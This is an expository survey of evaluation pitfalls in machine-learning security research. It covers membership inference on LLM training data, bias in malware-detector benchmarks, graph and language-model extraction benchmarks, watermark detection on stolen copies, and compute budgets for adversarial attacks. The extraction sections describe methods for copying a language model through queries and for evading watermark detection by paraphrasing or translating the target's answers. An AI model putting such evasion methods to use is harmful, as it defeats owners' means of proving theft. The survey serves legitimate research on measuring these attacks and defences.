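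Researchers can also insert random sequences into the training data and keep others from the same generator as non-members. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on CroissantLLM, whose training data contains such sequences. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.54 on sequences that occurred 10 times, 0.62 at 100 times and 0.70 at 1,000 times. Inserted sequences overlap little with other text, and varying the number of copies shows how attacks respond to stronger memorisation. But researchers have to insert them before training, and odd, heavily repeated text probably leaks more than ordinary documents. The choice of generator can also favour one attack. LLaMA-2 generated the CroissantLLM sequences, and the best attack used LLaMA-2 as its reference model. *Hubble* (2025) provides models trained on more natural text, including book passages, biographies and test questions, each inserted a random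 number of times or left out.

Fine-tuning a released model on a random half of a small dataset takes much less compute than pre-training. It suits questions about fine-tuning itself, for which companies often use sensitive data, but nobody knows how well the results carry over to pre-training. Emelyanov and colleagues report average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.89 for their own attack on fine-tuned models, far above the usual results on pre-training data. They fine-tuned on Russian material and acknowledge that adapting models to such a new domain may have raised the scores.

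If randomisation is impossible, researchers can try to correct the comparison afterwards, for example by taking texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Meeus and colleagues got a blind AUC of 0.53 for arXiv papers from February and March 2023. Even texts one month apart can differ, though. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to mention GPT-4, which came out in March. The approach also needs a reliable cutoff date and a source that publishes a lot every month.

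Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, instead searched the fully public training data of the OLMo 2 models for members that resemble the non-members in word frequencies, length and, where possible, date and quality. Blind attacks, which don't use the model, had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 in all nine kinds of text. The best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68.

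That average looks much better than the results on Pythia largely because of maths problems from purpose-built datasets. The eight more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. The 0.59 may still partly reflect differences between members and non-members that word counts miss. For three kinds of text, for example, the members lie just above the developer's quality threshold and the non-members just below it.

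Shi and colleagues also built a version with randomly chosen, unmatched members. Its results show that a poor split can distort the ranking of attacks as well as inflate their scores. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of an attack based on the model's plain loss rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib, which adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses, fell by 0.31. Changing only the split therefore shifted the difference between the two attacks by 0.60. Across all attacks and kinds of text, the largest change in a single AUC was 0.42.

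*Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) corrects each attack's scores separately. It uses the available non-members to estimate how scores depend on a text's content, then predicts what non-members with the members' mix of content would have scored. This is promising where matching leaves too few texts, but the estimated relationship must also hold for content that is rare among the available non-members.

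### Whether an attack can prove training

A benchmark with a random split can show which attack is better on a particular model. A publisher who accuses a developer of training on an article also needs to know the chance that the attack would flag a model that had not trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that nobody outside the company can estimate this for commercial models, because doing so would require training the same model again without the article.

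Testing the attack on other articles doesn't establish its false-positive rate on the disputed one, even if the articles are similar. Suppose that half of all training runs without the disputed article would by chance produce a model with a suspiciously low loss on it, while the loss on every other new article stays high. The attack would then have a false-positive rate of zero on the other articles but 50% on the disputed one.

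Comparing the article with its own unpublished drafts also fails, because other pages in the training data may discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and that a developer had removed every page of the novels from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an unused alternative, "Leo Osborne", because so many other web pages discuss the books.

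The same paper proposes three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: hidden random strings, watermarks in the text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. To use a random string, a publisher draws one of *N* possible strings at random and hides it in a web page. If the model never trained on that string, the draw had no influence on the model, so the string's rank by loss among all *N* is random, and the chance that it lands in the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. With a million possible strings and a threshold of 1,000 set in advance, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%. This method protects only owners who prepared their texts before the developer collected them.

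*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMo 2 in which 13 matched pairs of texts were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training, using a comparison model trained identically except for the disputed texts. Attacks without a reference model scored close to chance on non-members of similar difficulty. The position of Zhang and colleagues therefore looks too pessimistic for anyone who can train the comparison model, but their argument still holds for outside claimants, who usually can't.

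### Malware detectors and the order of time

The age of apps causes a different problem in malware detection. A detector in use has to classify apps that appeared after it was trained. If researchers split ten years of apps at random, the detector trains on many apps that are newer than those in the test set. It may train on later variants of a malicious program and then be tested on the original. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this temporal bias.

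A time-ordered split avoids this problem by training on every app from before a chosen date and testing on later ones. The harmless and malicious apps should also come from the same months. Otherwise the detector can learn to recognise old apps instead of malicious ones, much as the blind classifiers did on WikiMIA. Both steps require a date for each app, and *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) recommends using the date the app was released to the market.

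Test sets also often contain far too much malware. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| Share of malware in the test | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 31.3% |

The detector is the same in every row. It would look ready for use on a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, but in an app store with 1% malware, more than two thirds of its alarms would be false. Researchers call an unrealistic class ratio "spatial bias".

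TESSERACT, a 2019 evaluation framework for Android malware detectors, set out conditions for avoiding both biases. It also introduced area under time (AUT), which summarises a detector's score over a period of use, so a decline after a good first month lowers the AUT.

Such faults were common in the security literature. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls and found that 90% had sampling bias, meaning their data didn't represent what the system would face in practice. The 90% figure doesn't measure how much each result would change without the bias. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues have since used the 30 annotated papers to build an automatic checker for reviewers (*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, 2026). It detects seven of the pitfalls with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.92, though 30 papers are a small basis for such a tool.

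*McNdroid* (2026) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and found that they did far worse on apps from 2016 and later than on apps from 2014. But some detectors did better on apps from the latest years than on apps from 2016 and 2017, so a benchmark with a single later test year could give a misleading idea of how quickly detectors get worse.

*AndroTruth* (2025) compared random and time-ordered splits for classifiers that assign malware to families, and results were much lower on the time-ordered splits. One classifier's accuracy was 11.5% when its training data ended in 2020 and 29.9% when it ended in 2022. The later split also has more training data, so these figures don't separate the effect of time from that of sample size. A fair comparison would use training sets of equal size.

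Luck in the choice of dates also affects results, as luck in the choice of a random split does on graphs. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) moved the training and test periods along the same dataset and found that this could change which detector did better. Averaged over the periods, DREBIN, an older detector, had an AUT of 0.72 (standard deviation 0.06), and DEEPDREBIN, its neural-network version, had 0.70 (standard deviation 0.10).

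## Shared query sets and query budgets in model extraction

In model extraction, the attacker collects the surrogate's training data during the attack itself. A fair protocol therefore has to fix what the attacker may ask and what the target returns, as well as which records the owner trained on. A typical attack has four steps:

1. Choose the queries, which may be real inputs, such as photographs or the nodes of a public graph, or inputs that a program generates.
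2. Send them to the target and record the answers.
3. Train a surrogate to give the same answers.
4. Test the surrogate on inputs that were not among the queries.

Researchers score the surrogate *S* by fidelity, its agreement with the target *T*, and by accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. The two measures can rank attacks differently. On the citation graph Cora, Zhao and colleagues got the most accurate surrogate from an attack called MEA1, at 82.3%, above the 79.4% they report for an undefended target. MEA1 ranked only eighth of twelve in fidelity. The attack with the highest fidelity, DFEA_II, reached 96.8% but had an accuracy of only 80.6%, because it copied more of the target's mistakes. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants a working product, while fidelity matters more to one who wants to plan further attacks on the target.

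There is also a limit on how far the two measures can drift apart. Wherever surrogate and target agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree:

|accuracy(*S*) − accuracy(*T*)| ≤ 1 − fidelity

This makes it possible to work out from a published table roughly how good the target was, even if the table doesn't list it.

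### What a query count leaves out

Two attacks that each send 1,000 queries can receive very different amounts of information. If a target has ten classes and returns only a label, each answer carries at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. If it returns a probability for every class, each answer contains nine independent numbers, from which an attacker can also estimate how close the input is to a boundary between classes.

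The inputs also matter. An attacker with data like the owner's can query realistic cases, while one without any data has to invent inputs and may waste queries on cases that never occur. On a graph, an attacker who knows the real links can also pick well-placed nodes and tell which neighbours' features influenced each answer.

The literature on image classifiers shows how quickly such differences make results incomparable. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. They sort the attackers in those 47 papers by three kinds of knowledge:

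- Data: the attacker has images from the same distribution as the target's training data, other images of the same kind of thing, unrelated images, or no real images.
- Answers: the target returns labels, confidence scores, or explanations that highlight the influential parts of an image.
- Architecture: the surrogate has the same design as the target or a different one.

That allows 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 kinds of attacker for 47 papers, even before counting differences in query budget, which in some papers is a million or more. With so many possible combinations, Oliynyk and colleagues could compare only a small fraction of the attacks with one another. They had to infer most of the threat models (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) from the experiments, because few papers stated one, and some that did tested a different one.

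They also point out that earlier work overlooked the advantage of pre-training. Many surrogates start from a model already trained on a large image collection. If those images resemble the target's, the surrogate needs fewer queries, and the attack is credited with savings that came from the pre-training.

### The requirements and design of GraphIP-Bench

Zhao and colleagues built GraphIP-Bench to remove such differences from the study of stolen graph networks. They set out what a fair comparison needs:

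- one protocol with public splits, shared query sets, fixed budgets and a stated threat model, including whether the target returns labels or confidence scores, that treats attacks with and without real data on equal terms;
- measures of success that suit each method's goal, since a watermark is meant to prove ownership and not to prevent copying;
- the cost of each defence to legitimate users, measured under matched conditions;
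- computing time and memory;
- tests of attacks against defended models, with the ownership check run on the stolen copy;
- consistent names, standard hardware and software, and public seeds and tuning procedures.

This is a good list, and the fifth point in particular is rare in earlier work. The design follows from it.

| Part | Choice in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Graphs | Ten: four citation networks, two networks of co-authors, two of products bought together, and two heterophilic graphs |
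| Splits | Training, validation, test and query sets without overlap |
| Query budgets | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 times a full budget |
| Attacker's data | Node features and links, features only, links only, or neither |
| Attacks | Twelve, of which nine use real data and three generate their own |
| Defences | Twelve: four watermarks, one fingerprint, two that add noise to answers, two that round them and three that react to suspicious queries |
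| Seeds | 0, 1 and 2 |

Six of the attacks, MEA0 to MEA5, are variants from a single 2022 study. CEGA picks nodes by their position in the graph and the target's uncertainty about them, AdvMEA alters its queries adversarially, and Realistic trains a second model to fill in missing links. Of the three data-free attacks, DFEA_I uses the target's scores for all classes, DFEA_II uses only labels, and DFEA_III uses labels and also trains two surrogates to agree with each other. Attacks that make the same number of queries under this protocol can therefore still get different amounts of information from the target.

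The benchmark has three tracks. One runs every attack on undefended targets, another measures every defence on the model it protects, and the third runs every attack on every defended model.

The four data conditions distinguish attacks less well than one might expect. Averaged over seven homophilic graphs and all budgets, MEA0 has a fidelity of 83.8% with features and links, 84.7% with features only, 85.2% with links only and 19.6% without any real data. DFEA_III stays between 89.7% and 89.8% in all four conditions because it never uses real data.

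AmazonRatings, one of the heterophilic graphs, is an exception. At each budget, MEA1's fidelity is identical to the decimal whether it has only features, only links or neither, and it reaches 94.4% at the full budget. On the seven homophilic graphs, the same attack averages 60.3% with real data and 19.0% without. Because the AmazonRatings figures are identical, it is more likely that the switch for removing the data had no effect in those runs than that real data makes no difference on this graph.

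### The Computers graph, budget by budget

The Computers graph, on which two attacks swapped ranks as the budget grew, contains 13,752 products in ten classes. The full results below show fidelity in percent, with the standard deviation over three seeds, for an attacker that has both features and links.

| Attack | Fidelity at 0.05 | Fidelity at 0.25 | Fidelity at 1.00 | Accuracy at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
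| MEA4 | 38.4 ± 13.4 | 63.6 ± 4.0 | 83.7 ± 4.3 | 71.7 |
| DFEA_III | 72.9 ± 5.5 | 72.9 ± 3.1 | 82.1 ± 2.8 | 46.1 |
| MEA0 | 51.0 ± 7.0 | 67.0 ± 1.5 | 80.5 ± 4.6 | 71.4 |
| MEA3 | 53.8 ± 3.0 | 67.6 ± 6.2 | 79.5 ± 5.2 | 70.7 |
| MEA5 | 61.3 ± 4.3 | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 76.3 ± 4.2 | 70.1 |
| MEA2 | 51.0 ± 7.5 | 65.2 ± 2.4 | 68.3 ± 8.0 | 41.5 |
| Realistic | 64.5 ± 33.7 | 67.7 ± 45.3 | 67.0 ± 44.8 | 1.1 |
| MEA1 | 41.5 ± 15.5 | 46.2 ± 5.5 | 56.3 ± 12.6 | 53.0 |
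| DFEA_I | 67.5 ± 12.4 | 60.3 ± 25.5 | 55.8 ± 28.2 | 45.4 |
| CEGA | 36.0 ± 25.0 | 43.4 ± 17.5 | 54.1 ± 33.4 | 39.6 |
| DFEA_II | 43.9 ± 8.1 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 30.1 |
| AdvMEA | 35.5 ± 17.8 | 26.9 ± 22.4 | 22.8 ± 11.8 | 16.8 |

MEA4 ranks tenth of twelve at the smallest budget and first at the largest. DFEA_III leads at budgets of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.50, and DFEA_I leads at 0.10. Testing at only one budget could therefore have put any of these three first.

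MEA4 trails DFEA_III by 34.5 points at the smallest budget, more than three standard errors, so it very probably needs many queries. At the full budget it leads by 1.6 points with a standard error of about 3, which is no evidence that it is better. Its accuracy at that budget, though, is much higher than DFEA_III's, at 71.7% against 46.1%.

Results on PubMed, a citation graph, vary much less and are better evidence that the budget can change the winner. At the smallest budget, MEA2 ranks eighth with 80.5%, against 94.5% for DFEA_I. At the full budget, it ranks first with 96.8%, against 95.1% for DFEA_III, and both standard deviations are below half a percentage point.

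Zhao and colleagues also summarise each attack by the budget at which it reaches 90% of its own best fidelity. This is a poor measure of how good an attack is, because one that never learns much reaches that level immediately. On the large citation graph OGBN-Arxiv, MEA2 has a fidelity of 52.8% at every budget, so it counts as perfectly efficient even though DFEA_I reaches about 81%. The number of queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity, such as 80%, would be more useful.

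One of the paper's main conclusions, that heterophilic graphs are systematically harder to steal, doesn't fit the Computers results well. At a budget of 0.25, the best attack reaches 72.9% on Computers, a homophilic graph, compared with 80.8% on RomanEmpire, the most heterophilic of the ten, and more than 94% on AmazonRatings.

### Surrogates and targets that collapsed

DFEA_II has the same entry, 28.4 ± 20.5, at four budgets in a row. Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix that, with each of the three seeds, the surrogate had collapsed and put every product in a single class. Its fidelity was therefore the share of products that the target puts in that class, which doesn't change with the budget.

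They then ran the attack with ten seeds.

| Budget | Queries | Three seeds | Ten seeds | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 687 | 43.9 ± 8.1 | 47.2 ± 14.6 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.10 | 1,375 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 50.7 ± 21.0 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 3,438 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 48.2 ± 23.6 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 6,876 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 44.3 ± 22.6 | 5 of 10 |
| 1.00 | 13,752 | 28.4 ± 20.5 | 44.1 ± 23.9 | 6 of 10 |

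The attack's new mean is 16 to 22 points higher at the four affected budgets because the original three seeds were unlucky. But the new mean doesn't represent a typical run, since it averages successful runs with collapsed ones. The share of collapsed runs and the fidelity of the rest would describe the attack better. The main table still has the three-seed figures.

Realistic ranks second of twelve at a budget of 0.25, with a mean fidelity of 67.7%, but its surrogates are right about only 1.1% of products. That mean, with a standard deviation of about 45 points over three runs, implies that two surrogates agreed with their targets almost everywhere and one almost nowhere. In the two runs with high agreement, the attack seems to have closely copied targets that were nearly always wrong, since the surrogates were nearly always wrong too.

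The other attacks probably faced different targets. By the inequality above, the targets in MEA4's runs at the full budget had an average accuracy of at least 71.7 − 16.3 = 55.4%, while those in Realistic's runs averaged at most 1.1 + 33.0 = 34.1%. These ranges don't overlap, even though both attacks used seeds 0, 1 and 2 on the same graph. Either the attacks faced differently trained targets or the researchers measured accuracy and fidelity on different nodes. The first is more likely because the logs record a target training time for every attack run, which suggests that each run trained its own target.

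This matters for the whole table because most of the benchmark uses a graph convolutional network with 16 hidden units as the target, and that network is very unstable on Computers. Its accuracy without any attack is 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. A version with 128 hidden units, built with a different software library, scores 75.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Much of the spread in the attack results may therefore come from the targets. A better protocol would train one target per seed, check that it works, publish it and run all twelve attacks on it. The differences between attacks would then be paired, as they are when two attacks use the same test examples.

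### What "shared queries" can mean

If two attacks pick nodes by different rules, they can't send the same queries without one of them giving up its rule. An attack that generates its inputs doesn't use the query set at all. The demand for shared queries can therefore mean that attacks

- draw from the same pool of inputs,
- send exactly the same inputs from that pool, or
- learn from one saved record of inputs and answers.

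Training every attack on the same saved record of queries and responses isolates the effect of the training method. Having attacks select their queries from a common pool tests selection and training together. Attacks that generate their own inputs can have only the number of queries in common.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a language-model benchmark that shares two authors with the one for graphs. Four of their six attacks take the same queries from a common pool. A fifth, Model Leeching, inserts queries from the pool into its own templates, and the sixth, QEDKS, expands a few seed questions with templates and follow-up questions. When they vary the budget, two of the attacks learn from the same saved record at each size. Readers can therefore tell which comparisons are about training alone.

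The graph benchmark is less clear about this, and even the size of its full budget is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues state in one place that the budget is a fraction of the test set, but in their ten-seed rerun the full budget on Computers is 13,752 queries, the number of nodes in the whole graph. For CoauthorCS, which has 18,333 nodes, they place 300 queries between the budgets 0.05 and 0.10. This fits a fraction of the test set but not a fraction of all nodes, because 5% of the nodes would already be 917 queries.

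If the full budget equals the number of nodes, it conflicts with the rule that the query set shares no nodes with the other three sets. DFEA_II can send 13,752 queries because it generates them. An attack that queries real nodes would either run out of permitted nodes early, which makes the budgets unequal, or start to query test nodes, which inflates its fidelity.

One result is a reason to check whether the query and test nodes overlap. On CoauthorCS, DFEA_II agrees with the target on 100.0% of test nodes at the full budget, with a standard deviation of 0.0. An attack that sees only labels for invented inputs would be unlikely to match the target on every real node in all three runs. The result is consistent with the test nodes having been among the queries, but doesn't prove that they were. Comparing the lists of query and test nodes would show whether they overlap.

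A very large budget also leaves less room for attacks to differ in which nodes they query. On AmazonRatings with features only, MEA0, MEA1, MEA3, MEA4 and MEA5 all score 94.4 ± 1.0% at the full budget, but between 85.8% and 92.1% at the smallest. At the full budget they have probably all queried the same nodes and trained the same surrogate. Small budgets are therefore the most informative for a benchmark meant to compare ways of choosing queries.

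### Tuning and agreement with the original papers

Zhao and colleagues call for a public tuning procedure, but their own is hard to reconstruct from their paper. They promise a unified hyperparameter search in the introduction. According to the appendix on configurations, the attacks mostly keep their default learning rate and dropout, while a grid search chose one setting per defence for all ten graphs. They later say they did not tune individual methods beyond a sweep of the defence settings on Cora and Computers. These statements are consistent if "unified" means that no method got special treatment, but then the attacks were hardly tuned, and a method with good defaults had an advantage.

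The watermarking defence ImperceptibleWM reduced accuracy on Cora by 0.34 points in its original paper, where the researchers tuned it for each dataset. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed setting and report a drop of about 7.5 points, which they attribute partly to the lack of tuning. The 7.5 figure is also doubtful, because it compares the 79.4% accuracy of the 16-unit network with a score of 71.94% for a watermarked network with 128 units, and their results table lists the second score as F1, not accuracy.

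They also compared their versions of the attacks with the original results on Cora, as far as the settings allowed. Most results differ by up to 14 points, which they regard as good agreement. But at the full budget, ten of the twelve attacks lie within about 8 points of each other, so differences of that size can easily change a ranking. The ranking of the six MEA variants did change. MEA2 moved from third in the original study, with 80.9%, to first in the new runs, with 94.8%, and MEA0 moved from first, with 89.6%, to fourth, with 92.4%. The splits, budgets and amounts of real data all changed between the two studies, so nobody can say which change was responsible.

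### Ownership marks on the stolen copy

A watermark for a graph neural network is a hidden behavior that the owner trains into the model, such as a particular answer to inputs with a secret pattern. If a rival's model behaves the same way, the owner has evidence of theft. Most studies check that the watermark can be detected in the protected model, but the owner needs to detect it in the copy.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by running all twelve attacks on each protected model at a budget of 0.25. These are the results for Computers, in percent.

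| Defence | Median fidelity of the copies | Mark found on the protected model | Mark found on the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 71.1 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| Integrity | 49.1 | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| RandomWM | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| SurviveWM | 74.6 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| ImperceptibleWM | 84.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The copies of the model with ImperceptibleWM match its answers on most products but show no trace of the watermark. This is plausible because a surrogate learns only from the answers to its queries, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret pattern has no reason to include it in them. A larger query budget doesn't reliably help the owner. On RomanEmpire, the rate for BackdoorWM stayed between 0% and 5.9% across nine combinations of budget and answer type.

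The figures for the other defences are harder to interpret. Integrity is a fingerprint, a record of how the model answers certain inputs, so its 100% only means that the model matches a record of its own answers. For SurviveWM, a separate table in the same paper gives the rate on the protected Computers model as 11.1%, not 100%. If the lower figure is right, the watermark barely worked even on the protected model, and 10.0% on the copies is hardly a loss. With ten classes, guessing alone could produce about 10%. A proper test would also run each check on models that were not copied from the protected one, since 59.2% is strong evidence of copying only if those models score much lower.

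The comparison between defences is also uneven, although the aim was to protect the same architecture throughout. Most defences protect the 16-unit version of the standard network, but ImperceptibleWM protects the 128-unit version, and RandomWM protects a different type of network, GraphSAGE, with 128 hidden units. Copies of these two models have the highest fidelity in the table, which may only mean that larger, better-trained models are easier to imitate. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem when they measure the loss of accuracy, where they compare each defence with an unprotected network of its own type, and the joint results need the same comparison.

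Defences that make copying harder can also reduce the protected model's accuracy. AdaptMisinfo, which gives misleading answers to suspicious queries, left the protected model with an accuracy of 41.0% on Cora, about half the normal figure. Low fidelity in the copy would be of little use to an owner whose paying customers get such answers. Returning only the top label doesn't reduce accuracy, and the owner's marker still shows up every time, but only because the label never changes. Zhao and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't establish ownership.

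### Language models

Fidelity means something different for language models, because two long answers are almost never identical. Liu and colleagues measure it with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how similar two texts are. They also measure accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and how often the surrogate repeats four-word sequences. In the attack experiments, the target is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the surrogate starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each attack has 1,000 queries.

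| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy (%) | Similarity to the target | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Pairs of target and surrogate answers, with the target's preferred | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | The target's answers | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Short answers cut out of the target's replies | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | The target's answers to generated questions | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
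| LoRD | The target's answers compared with the surrogate's own attempts | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | A contest with a second model that tells the two apart | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Model Leeching nearly ties for the highest accuracy but has by far the lowest similarity, because its surrogate is never trained on a complete reply. How well the attack appears to work therefore depends on the measure.

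The leads in accuracy at the top are too small to be meaningful. SODA leads SeqKD by 0.02 points, but a later table in the paper lists SeqKD's accuracy as 58.29%, 2.8 points below its first result, with a similarity of 0.374. Both SeqKD results used the same budget and, according to the description, the same pair of models.

A larger gap is that the table omits the surrogate's score before the attack. The surrogate, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can already answer many of these questions and comes from the same model family as the target, so part of the 61%, perhaps most of it, is ability the attacker had from the start. Oliynyk and colleagues noticed this advantage of pre-training with images, and it is probably much bigger here. The increase over the surrogate's original score would better measure what an attack stole.

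More queries helped less than they did on graphs. Liu and colleagues tried four of the attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Accuracy stayed about the same for SeqKD, rose slightly for SODA, and fell for Model Leeching and QEDKS. At 10,000 queries, the copies made by SeqKD and SODA also became much less similar to the target and more repetitive. Extra data would not normally make a copy worse, so the training settings may suit small datasets better. Researchers who vary the budget in a benchmark should tune each attack's training settings on validation data at every budget before concluding that more queries do not help.

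Marks in the target's text often failed to reach the surrogate, much as they did on graphs. Liu and colleagues used a control that the graph results above lack, a second surrogate trained on unmarked answers to the same queries. They counted a mark as inherited only if the detector scored the first surrogate higher than the control. One of the three marking methods, ADFP, often left no signal. With another, Radioactivity, the first surrogate sometimes scored lower than the control.

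The control also matters when the attacker tries to evade detection. In another test, the attacker paraphrased the marked answers, or translated them into French and back, before training on them. A low detector score afterwards shows evasion only if the mark was detectable before, and ADFP's mark was not. With Radioactivity, translation brought the detector's score closer to that of the unmarked surrogate, but accuracy fell from 58.05% to 48.62% and similarity from 0.377 to 0.088.

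The choice of queries also affected the defences. MMD and SEAT, two detectors that monitor incoming traffic, recognised QEDKS's generated questions but could hardly tell SeqKD's queries from ordinary use, because SeqKD takes its queries from the shared pool, which includes real conversations with chatbots. Sharing the pool makes the attacks comparable, but it also makes most of them hard to detect. In a benchmark that forced QEDKS to use the pool too, neither detector would have appeared to work.

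## Equal computation for attacks on image classifiers, and the limits of a standard attack

A benchmark of model extraction limits the number of queries because the attacker has to go through the owner's service. Researchers who test the robustness of image classifiers usually have the whole model on their own computers and can run it as often as they like, so they have to divide computation fairly among the attacks instead.

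### Perturbation limits and robust accuracy

The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change that an attack may make to an image. Researchers measure the size of a change in four ways, called norms:

- ℓ0 is the number of values in the image that change.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value.

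On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, attacks are usually limited to a perturbation of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. This means an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A model's robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the model still gets right. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a weak attack can miss vulnerable images. A poor choice of attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

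### Counting passes

Most attacks on a fully known model improve their change to the image step by step. A step typically needs a forward pass, which computes the model's scores for the image, and a backward pass, which computes how small changes to the image would affect those scores. Papers often give every attack the same number of steps and treat the comparison as fair.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation, because some also restart or search over their own settings. By default, most versions of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack repeat a 10,000-step run several times to find a good value for one setting. Some code also computes the gradients of two class scores separately, which doubles the number of backward passes. In the tests, one library's version of the EAD attack made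 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes per image, while the VFGA attack made 388 forward and 18 backward passes.

AttackBench therefore counts at the model, where no pass can escape the count:

1. It wraps the model in a counter that records every forward and backward pass, separately for each image.
2. It runs the attack's code without altering it.
3. Once an image has used 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero. The attack keeps running without an error but can make no more progress.
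4. It saves the smallest successful change found within the limit, even if the attack itself would have returned a later and worse one.
5. It stores the result under a hash of the image, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that other teams can check that they attacked the same images.

For an attack with one pass of each kind per step, the limit of 2,000 passes equals the customary 1,000 steps.

Passes are a better unit than steps, but they don't measure time. On ImageNet under the ℓ1 norm, the APGD attack made 1,366 passes per image and had a runtime of 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD made 1,998 passes per image and had a runtime of 339 seconds. AttackBench also gives forward and backward passes equal weight, although a backward pass usually takes more computation. It reports the forward and backward counts separately, along with the runtime, so readers can apply their own weights.

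The benchmark also has to compare attacks with different aims. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, while fixed-limit attacks search for any change within a given limit ε that does. AttackBench runs each fixed-limit attack at up to ten values of ε, doubling or halving the limit and then narrowing it down, and splits the 2,000 passes among these runs, so each run gets about 200. A researcher who only wants results at 8/255 would use all 2,000 passes at that limit, so AttackBench's ranking may not hold for that use.

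### The optimality score

AttackBench doesn't score attacks at a single ε. It draws a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the limit. A stronger attack pulls the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The optimality of attack *a* on one model is

optimality(*a*) = (ρ<sub>0</sub>ε<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>a</sub>) / (ρ<sub>0</sub>ε<sub>0</sub> − *A*<sub>best</sub>)

Here ρ<sub>0</sub> is the model's accuracy without an attack and *A*<sub>a</sub> is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and ε<sub>0</sub>. *A*<sub>best</sub> is the area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. ε<sub>0</sub> is the limit at which this best attack leaves no image correctly classified. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known result on every image.

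*AttackBench* prints the formula with the robust accuracy at ε<sub>0</sub> in place of ρ<sub>0</sub>. That value is zero for the best attack, so the score would become *A*<sub>a</sub>/*A*<sub>best</sub>, which rises as attacks get worse. The text makes it clear that ρ<sub>0</sub> is meant, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) print the formula correctly in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

A small invented example shows how the score works. The table gives the smallest successful change that each attack found, in steps of 1/255.

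| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 (misclassified without an attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets four of five images right, so ρ<sub>0</sub> = 0.8. The best attack needs a limit of 6 to fool it on all of them, so ε<sub>0</sub> = 6 and ρ<sub>0</sub>ε<sub>0</sub> = 4.8. Each image adds its distance, capped at 6 and divided by five, to the area:

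- *A*<sub>A</sub> = (2 + 4 + 4 + 6)/5 = 3.2
- *A*<sub>B</sub> = (2 + 3 + 6 + 6)/5 = 3.4
- *A*<sub>best</sub> = (2 + 3 + 4 + 6)/5 = 3.0

Attack A scores (4.8 − 3.2)/(4.8 − 3.0) = 0.89 and attack B scores 0.78. A comparison at a single limit could have favored either attack. At ε = 3, B fools the model on two of the four images and A on one. At ε = 4, A fools it on three and B on two, and at ε = 6, B fools it on all four and A on three.

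The score also depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. Suppose a third attack fails on images 1 to 3 but fools the model on image 4 with a change of 3. The best attack now needs a limit of 4, so ε<sub>0</sub> drops from 6 to 4. A's score falls to 0.50 and B's to 0.75. Their order has reversed, although neither attack has changed, because A's advantage on image 3 was at limits above the new ε<sub>0</sub>.

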